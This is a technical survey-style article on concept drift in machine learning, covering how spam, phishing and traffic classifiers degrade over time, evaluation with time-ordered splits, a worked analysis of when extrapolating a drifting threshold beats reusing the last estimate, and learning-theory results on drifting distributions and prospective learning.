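# Learning from past drift: when a model can anticipate how its data will change

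## What changes over time, and what extrapolation adds to retraining

People train a machine-learning model on data up to some date, then use it on data that arrive later. If the process that generates the data changes in the meantime, the model's errors usually grow. Researchers call this change *drift*, or *concept drift*, and most of their work on it concerns detecting drift and repairing the model afterwards. A smaller group of researchers studies whether a model can be adapted in advance, which they call *temporal domain generalization*. They measure how the data changed from one period to the next, assume that the change will continue in some regular way, and fit a model to a future period that has no data yet.

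The damage from drift varies a lot. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared a news model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. On later months, the stale model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word) was 30% higher. *AURA* (2026) reports a much milder decline for a malicious email detector. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed threats and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector, stayed above 0.953 on mail from 2017 to 2021 and fell to between 0.9245 and 0.9388 on mail from 2022 to 2025. The test probably understates the change in a real mailbox, because the legitimate messages came from the old Enron archive and only the phishing half of the data changed over the years.

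### The setting

For each past period $t$ from 1 to $T$, say a month, the learner has a sample $D_t$ of labeled inputs drawn from a joint distribution $P_t(X,Y)$. For a spam filter, $X$ is a message and $Y$ is "spam" or "legitimate". Drift means that $P_t(X,Y)$ differs from one period to another. At the end of period $T$, the learner must produce a model for period $T+h$, where $h$ is the horizon. It may not use inputs or labels from after $T$, either to train the model or to choose the method's settings.

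*Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (Bai, Ling and Zhao, 2022) poses the problem for $h=1$ and adds the assumption that the distribution changes "by following some patterns". Extrapolation depends on this assumption because, after any given history, a trend could either continue or reverse. The learner has the same data in both cases and so must produce the same model, and whatever it gains by relying on the trend if it continues is offset by a loss if it reverses. Madaan and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that, without assumptions about how the data change, no algorithm can guarantee the best performance on every possible future. Whether a particular kind of data follows a pattern is an empirical question.

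### Inputs, label frequencies, and the relation between them

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, and any of the factors can move.

Changes in the label frequencies $P(Y)$ are the easiest to see. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, combined one archive's spam from 2002 (about 146 messages a week, give or take 55) with his own saved legitimate mail (about 12 a week). The weekly share of spam ranged from .67 to .99. The exact range means little because the mailbox combines two people's mail, but in a month of real mail recorded by a single user, the daily share varied even more, from .32 to .9. Such swings change the probability that a given message is spam, even when the wording of spam and legitimate mail stays the same. If a message's wording is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, Bayes' rule gives the message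 a 17% chance of being spam in the .67 week and a 91% chance in the .99 week.

The relation $P(Y \mid X)$ can also change because the content of a class changes. Fawcett notes that words such as *nigeria* and *assistance* were not strong predictors of spam before the "Nigerian money" scam, but became so while it ran. The relation can also change because people change their minds about the label. *A Systematic Study of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) points out that what counts as spam depends partly on the user's interpretation, so a message that a user once welcomed can later count as spam.

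If only the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, the mailbox contains a different mix of messages, but each message keeps the label it would have had before. This is called *covariate shift*. Something close to it happened when spammers started using language models. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that AI tools generated 51% of spam in April 2025, that attackers used them mainly to clean up spelling and grammar, and that tactics such as urgency and pressure stayed largely the same. The kind of drift this causes depends on the filter's features as well as on how the spam changed. The inputs have changed for a filter based on tactics, but their relation to the labels has hardly changed, whereas that relation has changed for a filter that counts typing errors, because clean prose used to be a sign of legitimate mail.

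The vocabulary is inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) tabulates the competing names and includes "concept shift" both for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ and for any sudden change. It is safer to state which distribution changes.

### Trends, cycles, breaks and opponents

Whether anyone can forecast a change depends more on how a factor changes over time than on which factor changes. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a drift by when it starts and when it is complete. If the two coincide, the drift is abrupt. Otherwise, during the transition, either the old and new distributions coexist in changing proportions or a single distribution evolves.

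Drift can be gradual without following a trend. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) distinguishes change in small steps from *incremental* change, in which every step leads further from the old state and closer to the new one. If the share of spam wanders up and down by two percentage points a month, it changes gradually, but a forecaster has no trend to extrapolate. Forecasting is more promising when change is steady. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) illustrates that the coefficients of a simple classifier at successive moments then form a time series, which one can try to forecast like any other.

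When change repeats, a learner needs a longer memory, because the useful evidence lies a whole cycle back. In Fawcett's week-by-week count of spam terms, *christmas* bursts late in 2002 and "presumably reappears" every year, though one year of data can't confirm this. Last December's model may suit this December better than November's does, and a learner that continues the slope from October to November will overshoot when the season turns. In *FreKoo++*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier extrapolation methods because most of them assume smooth change between neighbouring periods.

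Other changes are breaks, which are abrupt and can't be predicted from earlier data. In April 2003, spammers began advertising decks of playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign flooded mailboxes but soon abated, and few of its distinctive terms kept much predictive power. Mail from March would not have helped a model foresee it. According to Fawcett, real spam combines constant, periodic and episodic behaviour, so even a very good forecaster could anticipate only part of it.

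Spammers also react to the filter. When filters began to check subject lines and then message bodies for telltale phrases, spammers broke the phrases up with stray punctuation and invisible formatting code. Some filters learned to strip these out and treat them as evidence of spam, and spammers then padded their messages with ordinary English words. How spammers change next depends on the current defence, and acting on a successful forecast gives them a reason to do something else. This kind of feedback can also occur without an opponent. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies *performative* drift, in which a model's predictions alter the data that arrive later.

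### Ways to respond, and what each one needs

Keeping the old model requires nothing from the new period, and where drift is slow it may be the sensible choice.

Retraining requires the most data because it needs both new inputs and their labels. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) describes a light version, in which the system recalculates a phishing classifier's features every day as the sending networks change. The classifier, in use with the security company Barracuda Networks, found additional attacks without raising more false alarms.

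Adaptation uses new inputs without labels. It can correct for a change in $P(X)$ and, under further assumptions, for a change in $P(Y)$. But it cannot detect from unlabelled messages alone that users have started to call the same newsletter spam.

Extrapolating drift requires a timestamped history that is long and regular enough to show a pattern, but no inputs or labels from the new period.

Extrapolation is most clearly attractive where labels arrive late. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a bank that predicts which borrowers will default has to wait for the loans to run before it learns which ones did. In other applications, labels hardly arrive at all. *SEROA* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) classifies encrypted network traffic by type of service and notes that the true service is usually unavailable once the classifier is in operation. A retrained model can also become outdated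 quickly. *DRIFT* (2026) tests detectors of the domain names that malware generates, and finds that detectors trained on 2023 data start with fairly low error rates but degrade rapidly within one or two years.

The other usual argument for extrapolation is cost. Madaan and colleagues write that training large models is so expensive that frequent retraining becomes economically impractical. But methods that extrapolate a model's weights need a series of past models, which weakens the argument at least for those methods. In their experiments, Madaan and colleagues update the model in every period anyway. Extrapolation could then cover the time between the last update and the day of use, or let the operator go longer without a new update, but it does not remove the need for the updates that produced the series.

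### The models that extrapolation has to beat

Three simple models use only past data and do not forecast. The *pooled* model trains on all past periods together and ignores their dates (papers often call this ERM, for empirical risk minimization). The *last-period* model trains only on period $T$. The *incrementally updated* model trains on each period in turn, starting from the weights it had after training on the previous period.

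The pooled model has the most examples, but many are out of date, while the last-period model has only a few, all of them recent. Bai and colleagues give results for all three on seven datasets, taking most of the figures from earlier work by Nasery and colleagues. The first five rows show the percentage of wrong classifications and the last two show mean absolute error, so lower is better throughout.

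| Dataset | Pooled | Last-period | Incrementally updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons (synthetic) | 22.4 ± 4.6 | 14.9 ± 0.9 | 16.7 ± 3.4 |
| Rotated digits (artificial drift) | 18.6 ± 4.0 | 17.2 ± 3.1 | 10.1 ± 0.8 |
| Online news popularity | 33.8 ± 0.6 | 36.0 ± 0.2 | 34.0 ± 0.3 |
| Shuttle | 0.77 ± 0.1 | 0.91 ± 0.18 | 0.83 ± 0.07 |
| Electricity demand | 23.0 ± 3.1 | 25.8 ± 0.6 | 27.3 ± 4.2 |
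| House prices | 11.0 ± 0.36 | 10.3 ± 0.16 | 9.7 ± 0.01 |
| Appliance energy use | 10.2 ± 1.1 | 9.1 ± 0.7 | 8.9 ± 0.5 |

No column is best on every dataset, and the best one leads by clearly more than the spread between runs only on the rotated digits and the house prices. An extrapolation method should therefore be compared with all three. If it beats only the pooled model, the gain may come from favouring recent data rather than from anticipating change. The pooled model is still a necessary comparison, because extrapolating a trend that isn't there can increase error. On online news popularity, the pooled model had the lowest error of every method in the comparison, while DRAIN, the extrapolation method that Bai and colleagues propose, had the highest, at 38.3%. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the absence of strong drift in that dataset, which seems plausible.

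The incrementally updated model may be the hardest of the three to beat in practice. Madaan and colleagues use it as their "recent model", and no method they tried beat it consistently across their news, academic, satellite-image and portrait data.

### Why the test data must come last

Machine-learning researchers commonly shuffle a dataset and set aside a random part for testing. When the data drifts, this hides the effect of drift, because the training and test sets contain the same mixture of periods. A model tested on a message from October, for example, has been trained on other October messages, whereas a model in use can only be trained on messages from before the ones it classifies. A *time-ordered split* reproduces this condition by putting every training example before every test example.

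Liu and colleagues applied both procedures to a collection of encrypted traffic spanning about eleven months. With a random split, three existing classifiers each scored above 90% on macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes. When the researchers trained the classifiers on traffic from before 6 May 2021 and tested them on the rest, their scores fell to roughly 75%. In all five service classes, the traffic's features also differed more between training and test sets under the time-ordered split. This supports drift as the cause of the drop, although another factor, such as a difference in the amount of training data, could in principle produce a similar one.

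A single cut-off date still gives only one sample of the future, which may contain unusually little or unusually large change. It is better to move the cut-off forward and repeat the test, as Madaan and colleagues do by evaluating each month's model on the following twelve months. Tuning also has to exclude future data. A researcher who picks the strength of the extrapolation by trying several values on future data has used that data, even if the training set excluded it. Madaan and colleagues instead choose the value that would have worked best for the step from the previous period to the current one. The Wild-Time benchmark supplies dated datasets for such tests, and security researchers have drawn up stricter evaluation rules.

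### What one can extrapolate

Some methods extrapolate the model's weights. In DRAIN, a second network processes the weights for past periods in sequence and generates weights for the next period. Other methods extrapolate learned features by compressing the inputs into a representation and modeling how it changes over time. A third approach extrapolates the data themselves. *CODA* (2023) does this by simulating future examples, on which an ordinary model can then train.

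Forecasting every weight of a large network takes a lot of compute, so some methods forecast only a small add-on. *Prompting-based Temporal Domain Generalization* (2023) forecasts prompts, which are short learned inputs that steer a fixed model. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) forecasts part of an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

In every version, the learner has only estimates to work with. Yu and colleagues write the weights fitted to period $t$ as $\bar\theta_t = \theta^*(t) + \epsilon(t)$, where $\theta^*(t)$ are the best weights for the true distribution and $\epsilon(t)$ is the error that comes from a finite sample and from peculiarities of the period. The sequence $\bar\theta_1, \dots, \bar\theta_T$ is the *parameter trajectory*. The difference between consecutive points is the true change plus the difference between their errors. If those errors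 are independent and have equal variance, the difference has twice the error variance of a single estimate. Differences are even less reliable for neural networks, because two networks trained separately can compute nearly the same function with quite different weights. Madaan and colleagues therefore start each period's training from the previous period's weights, which keeps neighbouring points close together. The sampling error remains, so a learner that adds the last difference to its latest estimate also adds the error in that difference.

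## A moving threshold: when one step of extrapolation beats the last estimate

For a model with a single parameter, we can calculate exactly when repeating the last observed change helps more than the estimation error in that change hurts. The toy case below uses elementary algebra and is not a result from the literature.

Suppose a spam filter gives each message a score and flags the message if its score exceeds a threshold. Let $\theta_t$ be the best threshold in month $t$, and let $s_t = \theta_t - \theta_{t-1}$ be its change from the previous month. Each step $s_t$ has mean zero, variance $\tau^2$ and correlation $\rho$ with the step before. If $\rho$ is close to 1, each step is usually close to the one before. If $\rho$ is 0, the last step carries no information about the next one.

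The operator can't observe $\theta_t$. She estimates it from that month's labeled mail, and her estimate $\hat\theta_t = \theta_t + \epsilon_t$ has an error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the steps and of the errors in other months. At the end of month $T$ she sets the threshold for month $T+1$ to

$$f = \hat\theta_T + a\,(\hat\theta_T - \hat\theta_{T-1}),$$

where $a$ is the step factor. With $a=0$ she keeps the latest estimate, and with $a=1$ she adds the whole of the last observed change.

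Squared error is a reasonable measure of the harm from a misplaced threshold. If the share of spam rises smoothly with the score and passes one half at the best threshold, a slightly misplaced threshold misfiles only messages that are about equally likely to be spam or legitimate, and the number of extra mistakes grows roughly with the square of the threshold's distance from the best one.

### The best step factor

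Substituting the definitions into the forecast gives its error:

$$\theta_{T+1} - f = (s_{T+1} - a\,s_T) - (1+a)\,\epsilon_T + a\,\epsilon_{T-1}.$$

The bracket contains the true movement that the forecast missed, and the other two terms contain estimation error. They are independent, so their expected squares add up. The bracket contributes $\tau^2 - 2a\rho\tau^2 + a^2\tau^2$ and the noise contributes $(1+a)^2\sigma^2 + a^2\sigma^2$, which gives an expected squared error of

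$$E(a) = \tau^2(1 - 2a\rho + a^2) + (1 + 2a + 2a^2)\,\sigma^2.$$

Standing still costs $E(0) = \tau^2 + \sigma^2$. Repeating the whole change costs $E(1) = 2\tau^2(1-\rho) + 5\sigma^2$, so the noise counts five times instead of once. The full step is better only if

$$\tau^2(2\rho - 1) > 4\sigma^2.$$

Even with perfect estimates, then, the correlation has to exceed one half before it pays to repeat the whole change. Setting the derivative of $E(a)$ to zero gives the best compromise:

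$$a^* = \frac{\rho\tau^2 - \sigma^2}{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.8$, a strong trend with moderate noise, keeping the last estimate gives an expected squared error of 1.25. Taking the full step raises it to 1.65, of which 0.4 comes from the steps not repeating exactly and 1.25 from amplified noise. The best step factor is about 0.37, which lowers the error to about 1.05. Extrapolating the full trend is therefore worse than ignoring it, even though the trend is real and a smaller step helps.

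Other values, again with $\tau = 1$, show how quickly the noise takes over.

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Error at $a=0$ | Error at $a=1$ | Best $a$ | Error at best $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 5.40 | −0.07 | 1.99 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 | −0.17 | 1.21 |

In the last two rows the best step factor is negative, so the forecast is a weighted average of the last two estimates. At $a = -0.5$ it would be their plain mean. The same formula extrapolates when $\rho\tau^2 - \sigma^2$ is positive and averages when it is negative.

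In practice the operator doesn't know $\rho$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, but she doesn't need them separately. An observed change $\hat\theta_t - \hat\theta_{t-1}$ has variance $\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2$. Two consecutive observed changes share the error $\epsilon_t$ with opposite signs, so their covariance is $\rho\tau^2 - \sigma^2$. The best step factor is therefore the correlation between consecutive observed changes, which she can compute from her own records. Madaan and colleagues do something related for news models when they choose the step factor that would have worked one period earlier. However, the computed correlation is only an estimate. With two years of monthly changes its standard error is about 0.2, so an operator who measures 0.37 can't be very sure that the true value is well above zero.

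Noise also makes the trend harder to see. In the worked example, successive true steps have a correlation of 0.8, but successive observed steps have a correlation of only 0.37. If the true steps are uncorrelated, noise makes the observed steps negatively correlated, so each step seems to partly reverse the one before it even though the threshold is moving at random.

### Steady steps, reversals and longer horizons

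If the threshold rises by the same amount $d$ every month, reusing the last estimate gives an expected squared error of $d^2 + \sigma^2$. Extrapolating a full step from the last two estimates captures all of the movement and gives an error of $5\sigma^2$, so it is better when $|d|$ exceeds $2\sigma$. When $|d|$ is smaller than that, the last estimate is better, even though the trend is perfectly regular.

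With a constant step, though, the operator has no reason to use only two points. If she fits a straight line to the last $n$ estimates and extends it by one month, the squared error is $\sigma^2(4n+2)/(n(n-1))$. For $n=2$ this is the $5\sigma^2$ from before, and for $n=6$ it is about $0.87\sigma^2$, which is less than the error of the latest estimate about its own month. So with six monthly estimates, extrapolating is better than reusing the latest estimate for any $d$, provided the step stays constant over those six months and the next one.

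Longer periods can help for a similar reason. If she estimates the threshold once a quarter instead of once a month, a steady trend moves it three times as far between estimates, and three times as much mail shrinks $\sigma$ by a factor of $\sqrt 3$, so the ratio $d/\sigma$ grows about fivefold. But the trend has to last for quarters rather than months, and she updates the filter less often.

Repeating the last change does badly when the threshold reverses direction. Suppose there is no noise and the threshold, having just risen by $d$, now falls by $d$. The operator who kept the last estimate is off by $d$, while the one who repeated the change is off by $2d$, so her squared error is larger by $3d^2$. Had the threshold risen by $d$ again, hers would have been smaller by $d^2$. If each step has the same size and repeats the direction of the last one with probability $p$, extrapolating by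 the full step therefore lowers the expected squared error only when $p$ is above three quarters. For absolute error, the break-even probability is one half, so how cautious to be depends partly on how steeply the damage grows with the error.

What happens further ahead depends on whether the steps are related. If they are uncorrelated, the threshold's true position $h$ months later has spread with variance $h\tau^2$, and the latest estimate has an expected squared error of $h\tau^2 + \sigma^2$. An operator who instead repeats the last observed change $h$ times incurs

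$$h\tau^2 + h^2\tau^2 + (1 + 2h + 2h^2)\,\sigma^2.$$

When the monthly steps are random and independent, a longer horizon favors keeping the last estimate. Its expected squared error grows in proportion to the horizon, while the error from extrapolating the last observed step grows with the horizon's square. If the steps have standard deviation $\tau=1$ and the estimates have noise $\sigma=0.5$, the two errors at twelve months are 12.25 and about 234. If the step is a constant $d$, a longer horizon favors extrapolation instead. Repeating the observed step $h$ times beats keeping the last estimate when $d^2$ exceeds $(2 + 2/h)\sigma^2$, so the required step falls from $2\sigma$ at one month toward about $1.4\sigma$ at long horizons.

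### How much history to keep

When $\rho\tau^2$ is below $\sigma^2$, the best forecast averages the latest estimate with an older one. Since the early 1990s, learning theorists have worked out how far back to average when the target keeps moving.

In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994), the learner answers a yes-or-no question about one randomly drawn input in each period, then sees the correct answer. An adversary fixes the sequence of correct rules in advance, and the only restriction is that each rule may disagree with the previous one on at most a fraction $\Delta$ of the inputs. The learner discards examples beyond a certain age, picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of the remaining ones, and predicts with it.

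In this model, the labels are always correct and the distribution of inputs stays the same. Bartlett's 1992 model is closer to a real mailbox because it lets the joint distribution of inputs and labels change, again by at most $\Delta$ per step. The learner tries to do nearly as well as the best classifier in some fixed class. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) takes Bartlett's model as one of its starting points.

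The analysis comes down to two terms, which Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, call the statistical error and the drift error. If the learner trains on the $r$ most recent examples, its error in excess of the best classifier's is, up to constants, at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}} + r\Delta.$$

Here $\nu$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. It measures how flexible the class is, and for linear classifiers on $n$ features it equals $n+1$. The first term shrinks as the window grows because more examples reduce random error. The second term grows with the window because the oldest example comes from a distribution that may differ from the current one by up to about $r\Delta$.

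Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the best window and the error that goes with it:

$$r = \left(\frac{\nu}{4\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{error} \approx 1.9\,(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}.$$

For a linear classifier on nine features, $\nu = 10$. If the distribution changes by at most $\Delta = 0.001$ per example, the best window is about 136 examples, with a statistical error of 0.27 and a drift error of 0.14. The total of 0.41 is not a predicted error rate, because the true constants are not 1, but the scaling is informative. With a tenth of the drift, the window grows to 630 examples and the total error falls to 0.19. To halve the error, drift has to be eight times slower. Once the window is full, more past data doesn't help, whereas with a fixed distribution the statistical error keeps falling as examples accumulate.

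According to Mohri and Muñoz Medina, Long (1999) proved in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* that a learner can achieve the $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$ rate. No learner can improve on this rate in general, because Barve and Long show in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* that a learner can stay within $\epsilon$ of the best classifier only if the drift per step is at most of order $\epsilon^3/\nu$.

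When the labels are correct, the statistical error falls roughly as $\nu/r$ instead of $\sqrt{\nu/r}$, and balancing it against $r\Delta$ gives an error of order $\sqrt{\nu\Delta}$. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, trace this rate to Helmbold and Long and to a refinement by Long. To be wrong half as often, Rip van Winkle would have to wake four times as often at this rate, compared with eight times as often at the cube-root rate.

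Mislabeled examples don't always increase the error that much. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that flip at random, each with a probability below some limit under one half. The square-root rate is then still attainable in principle, up to logarithmic factors. But for linear classifiers, the paper gives an algorithm that runs in practical time and has error that grows with $\Delta^{1/3}$, along with strong though conditional evidence that no fast algorithm can scale better with the drift. A learner with limited computing time therefore seems to end up with the larger error anyway.

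### Counting only the drift that matters, and doing without a known rate

The bound is only as good as the measure of change behind $\Delta$. The older analyses use the $L_1$ distance, which sums the differences in probability over all possible inputs and labels and ranges from 0 to 2. Mohri and Muñoz Medina object that this distance ignores the classifiers in question, and they replace it with a *discrepancy*, the largest difference in expected loss that any classifier in the class $H$ shows between the two distributions:

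$$\operatorname{disc}(D, D') = \sup_{h \in H} \left| L_{D'}(h) - L_D(h) \right|.$$

Their example has two distributions of points in the plane, one stretching far upward and the other far downward, with the same spread from left to right. The two hardly overlap, so their $L_1$ distance is close to 2. But if the labels and all the classifiers depend only on the horizontal coordinate, each classifier has the same expected loss on both distributions, and the discrepancy is 0. Similarly, a spam filter that ignores the hour of sending stays just as accurate when the same messages start to arrive at a different time of day. The $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$ rate holds with $\Delta$ measured by discrepancy, which is never larger than the $L_1$ distance for a loss between 0 and 1 and is sometimes much smaller.

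Either way, the learner has to know $\Delta$ to choose the window. It can estimate the change when each period supplies many examples. Mohri and Muñoz Medina suggest treating a day of email as coming from one distribution and comparing days. Mazzetto (2024) points out in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* that this is impossible with a single example per period. Hanneke and colleagues found a way around the problem when the labels are correct. Some classifier in the class fits the current rule perfectly, so if no classifier in the class fits a stretch of recent examples with few mistakes, the rule must have changed during that stretch. Their learner extends the window into the past for as long as some classifier still fits well. Noisy labels make this test unreliable because they produce mistakes even without drift.

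Mazzetto and Upfal solved the noisy case. Their method starts with a window of one example. At each step, it computes the discrepancy between the last $r$ examples and the last $2r$. If chance alone could explain a discrepancy that large, the window doubles. Otherwise, the method stops and keeps $r$. For classification, the learner can measure the discrepancy by reversing the labels of the newer half of the last $2r$ examples, then training on all $2r$ as usual. A classifier that fits this mixture well must match the older labels and contradict the original labels of the newer half, which is possible only if the two halves differ.

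The method doesn't estimate the drift rate, yet its guarantee matches the best window's up to a constant factor and a very slowly growing logarithmic term. If the data don't drift, it keeps doubling its window until it uses nearly all of them, whereas a learner that relied on a pessimistic $\Delta$ would discard most of them.

The doubling method can also do better than a window chosen from the drift rate, even when that rate is known exactly. Mazzetto and Upfal construct a case in which the correct labels in two small intervals flip back and forth. The distribution changes by $\Delta$ at every step, but no past distribution is more than $\Delta$ away from the current one. The window gives an error of order $\Delta^{1/3}$, or 0.1 for $\Delta = 0.001$ with constants dropped. The doubling method keeps old examples, which are still nearly right, and its error approaches order $\Delta$ as the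 history grows. The practical obstacle is that the theory assumes the learner finds the best classifier exactly during training, which is computationally hard for many classes. Mazzetto and Upfal show that an approximation is enough if its quality is known, but the guarantee is then weaker.

### Limits on size, not on direction

These results limit how far the distribution can move in one step, but not its direction. Ma and colleagues' 2026 definition still does the same. For example, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, one threshold might rise by 0.001 at every step while another moves up or down by 0.001 at random. Both have $\Delta = 0.001$, so they get the same window and guarantee. Over 136 steps, the random threshold typically ends up about 0.012 from where it began, so old examples remain useful. The steady one moves 0.136, and a classifier fitted to the whole window trails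 it by about 0.07.

The drift term $r\Delta$ is thus at its worst when all the steps point the same way, which is also when an extrapolating learner would do best. The window method lags because its assumptions don't imply that the next step will resemble the last.

The lower bounds also apply to extrapolating learners, but only in the worst case, since they show that for each algorithm some permitted sequence defeats it. Helmbold and Long prove theirs, for linear classifiers and boxes, by imagining water trucks. A truck rolls down a dusty road at a known speed, either spraying or empty. Each minute someone names a random point on the road, and the learner guesses whether it is wet. The learner has an even chance of being right about the first point named behind the truck, and after that it knows whether the truck is spraying. With many trucks on many roads, it has to make many such guesses.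 The learner fails even though the motion is perfectly regular, because the change began too recently for it to have seen which trucks are spraying. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that a learner could exploit a trend with a long record.

The classical results justify *tracking*, which means preferring recent data and choosing sensibly how much of it to use. They give no reason to expect that anticipation works. Mohri and Muñoz Medina combine classifiers from different times with nonnegative weights that sum to one, and Helmbold and Long propose similar weights for past examples. Such weights keep a forecast within the range of the past estimates. The threshold forecast is $(1+a)\hat\theta_T - a\hat\theta_{T-1}$, so any forward step puts a negative weight on the older estimate. Extrapolating would not have helped on Mohri and Muñoz Medina's synthetic data anyway, because they rotated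 the target at each step by an angle drawn at random from a range symmetric around zero, which corresponds to $\rho = 0$. Their weighting beat both a uniform average and an average over the last 100 classifiers, though they supplied it with the true discrepancies.

An early paper, *Learning under persistent drift* (Freund and Mansour, 1997), considers changes that may be rapid but whose direction is relatively constant. It models them as a distribution that moves at a constant rate from one extreme to another, and it uses a simple weighting scheme to estimate a classifier's error, then minimizes that estimate.

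If the current distribution is a mixture of the two extremes and the proportions shift at a constant rate, then the error of any fixed classifier changes linearly over time. The learner can fit a line to a classifier's past error rates and extrapolate to the next period. This works even if the best classifier for that period has never been best before. In a least-squares fit over $n$ periods, roughly the oldest third get negative weights. The estimate has about four times the variance of a plain average over the same periods, but it has no lag, so under this assumption a longer history keeps reducing the error and the floor of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$ disappears. If the trend changes within those $n$ periods, the estimate is biased again, possibly by more than the average would have been.

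## Random sequences with a pattern: how far ahead prediction is possible

In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) start from the random process that generates the data, rather than from a bound on the size of each step. They ask when a learner can still predict well long after its last observation. An earlier paper with the same main title (2022) calls ordinary learners *retrospective* because what they learn is optimal for past data rather than future data.

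### Scoring predictions for the whole future

At time $t$ the learner has seen the data $z_{\le t}$. It commits itself to a predictor $g_s$ for every later step $s$ and gets no further data. Its *prospective risk* is the average loss it should expect over that whole future:

$$R_t(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=t+1}^{t+n}\ell\big(g_s(X_s),Y_s\big)\,\Big|\,z_{\le t}\right].$$

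In the examples below, the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The limsup covers processes whose running average never converges. When the average does converge, the risk is the expected long-run error rate. The *prospective Bayes risk* $R_t^*$ is the lowest risk any learner could achieve from the same past, even one given the exact probabilities of the process.

This test is harsh because no finite stretch of time affects an average over infinite time. A learner that predicts correctly for a thousand steps and then guesses scores no better than one that guesses from the start.

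### Coins with a fixed or alternating bias

The simplest examples have no informative inputs, only a sequence of 0s and 1s. The first is a coin that comes up 1 with a fixed probability $p = 0.2$. The best prediction is always 0, which is wrong 20% of the time, so a learner only has to find out which side is more common. Knowing the time doesn't change the best prediction.

De Silva and colleagues found that extrapolation can help even when the coin never changes. A learner with a badly chosen prior starts with a wrong estimate of $p$, which then moves toward the true value in a way the learner can calculate. By extrapolating that movement, the learner reached the lowest risk sooner than it did without extrapolation.

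Now suppose the coin comes up 1 with probability 0.2 at odd steps and 0.8 at even steps. Over time, half the results are 1s. A pooled model makes the same prediction at every step, so it is wrong 20% of the time on half the steps and 80% of the time on the other half. Its error is 50% however much data it has, and would be the same if the two probabilities were any $p$ and $1-p$. A learner that knows whether the step is odd or even can predict 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps, and is wrong only 20% of the time, however far ahead it predicts.

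Favoring recent data makes predictions worse. If each step supplied many coin flips, a last-period model would learn the opposite of the next step's bias and be wrong 80% of the time. The step factor from the threshold example, however, handles this case. Each change in the bias reverses the one before, so successive changes have correlation −1, and with exact estimates the best step factor is also −1. The forecast is then the second-latest estimate, which has the right bias.

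If the cycle has a known length of $T$ steps, the learner can group its data by position in the cycle and train an ordinary model on each of the $T$ groups. For monthly data with a yearly cycle, that means one model for each calendar month. The data needed grows at most in proportion to $T$. In simulations of the alternating coin, two learners that knew less about the pattern still reached the lowest risk but needed more observations. One didn't know that the two biases were mirror images, and the other had to detect when the bias changed.

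### A chain with no timetable

In the third example, each value depends on the one before. The sequence keeps its current value with probability 0.1 and switches with probability 0.9, which makes it a two-state *Markov chain*. Let $q_h$ be the probability that the value $h$ steps ahead equals the current one. It will be equal at step $h+1$ if it was equal at step $h$ and stayed, or was different and switched:

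$$q_{h+1} = 0.1\,q_h + 0.9\,(1-q_h) = 0.9 - 0.8\,q_h.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $q_{h+1} - \tfrac12 = -0.8\,(q_h - \tfrac12)$. Since $q_0 = 1$,

$$q_h = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(-0.8)^h.$$

The best forecast is the current value for even $h$ and the other value for odd $h$. It is wrong with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1 - 0.8^h).$$

An alternating coin with $p = 0.1$ has the same error one step ahead, but the errors soon diverge.

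| Steps ahead | Best error, alternating coin | Best error, chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Over a few steps the two sequences look alike, since both mostly alternate. After an unexpected repeat, the alternating coin returns to its original pattern, because the step number still sets the odds. In the chain, a repeat shifts everything that follows by one place. Predictions for the chain therefore depend on whether the number of repeats is even or odd, and a forecaster can hardly tell which it will be ten or twenty steps ahead. Probabilists say that such a chain *forgets* its starting state.

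The chain's long-run error is therefore one half. The forecaster's advantage over guessing at step $h$ is $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.8^h$. This sums to 2 over all future steps, so even someone who knows the chain perfectly should expect only two more correct predictions than a guesser. However, a learner that sees the current value before each prediction has an error of 10% indefinitely. A longer history without these updates would not achieve this.

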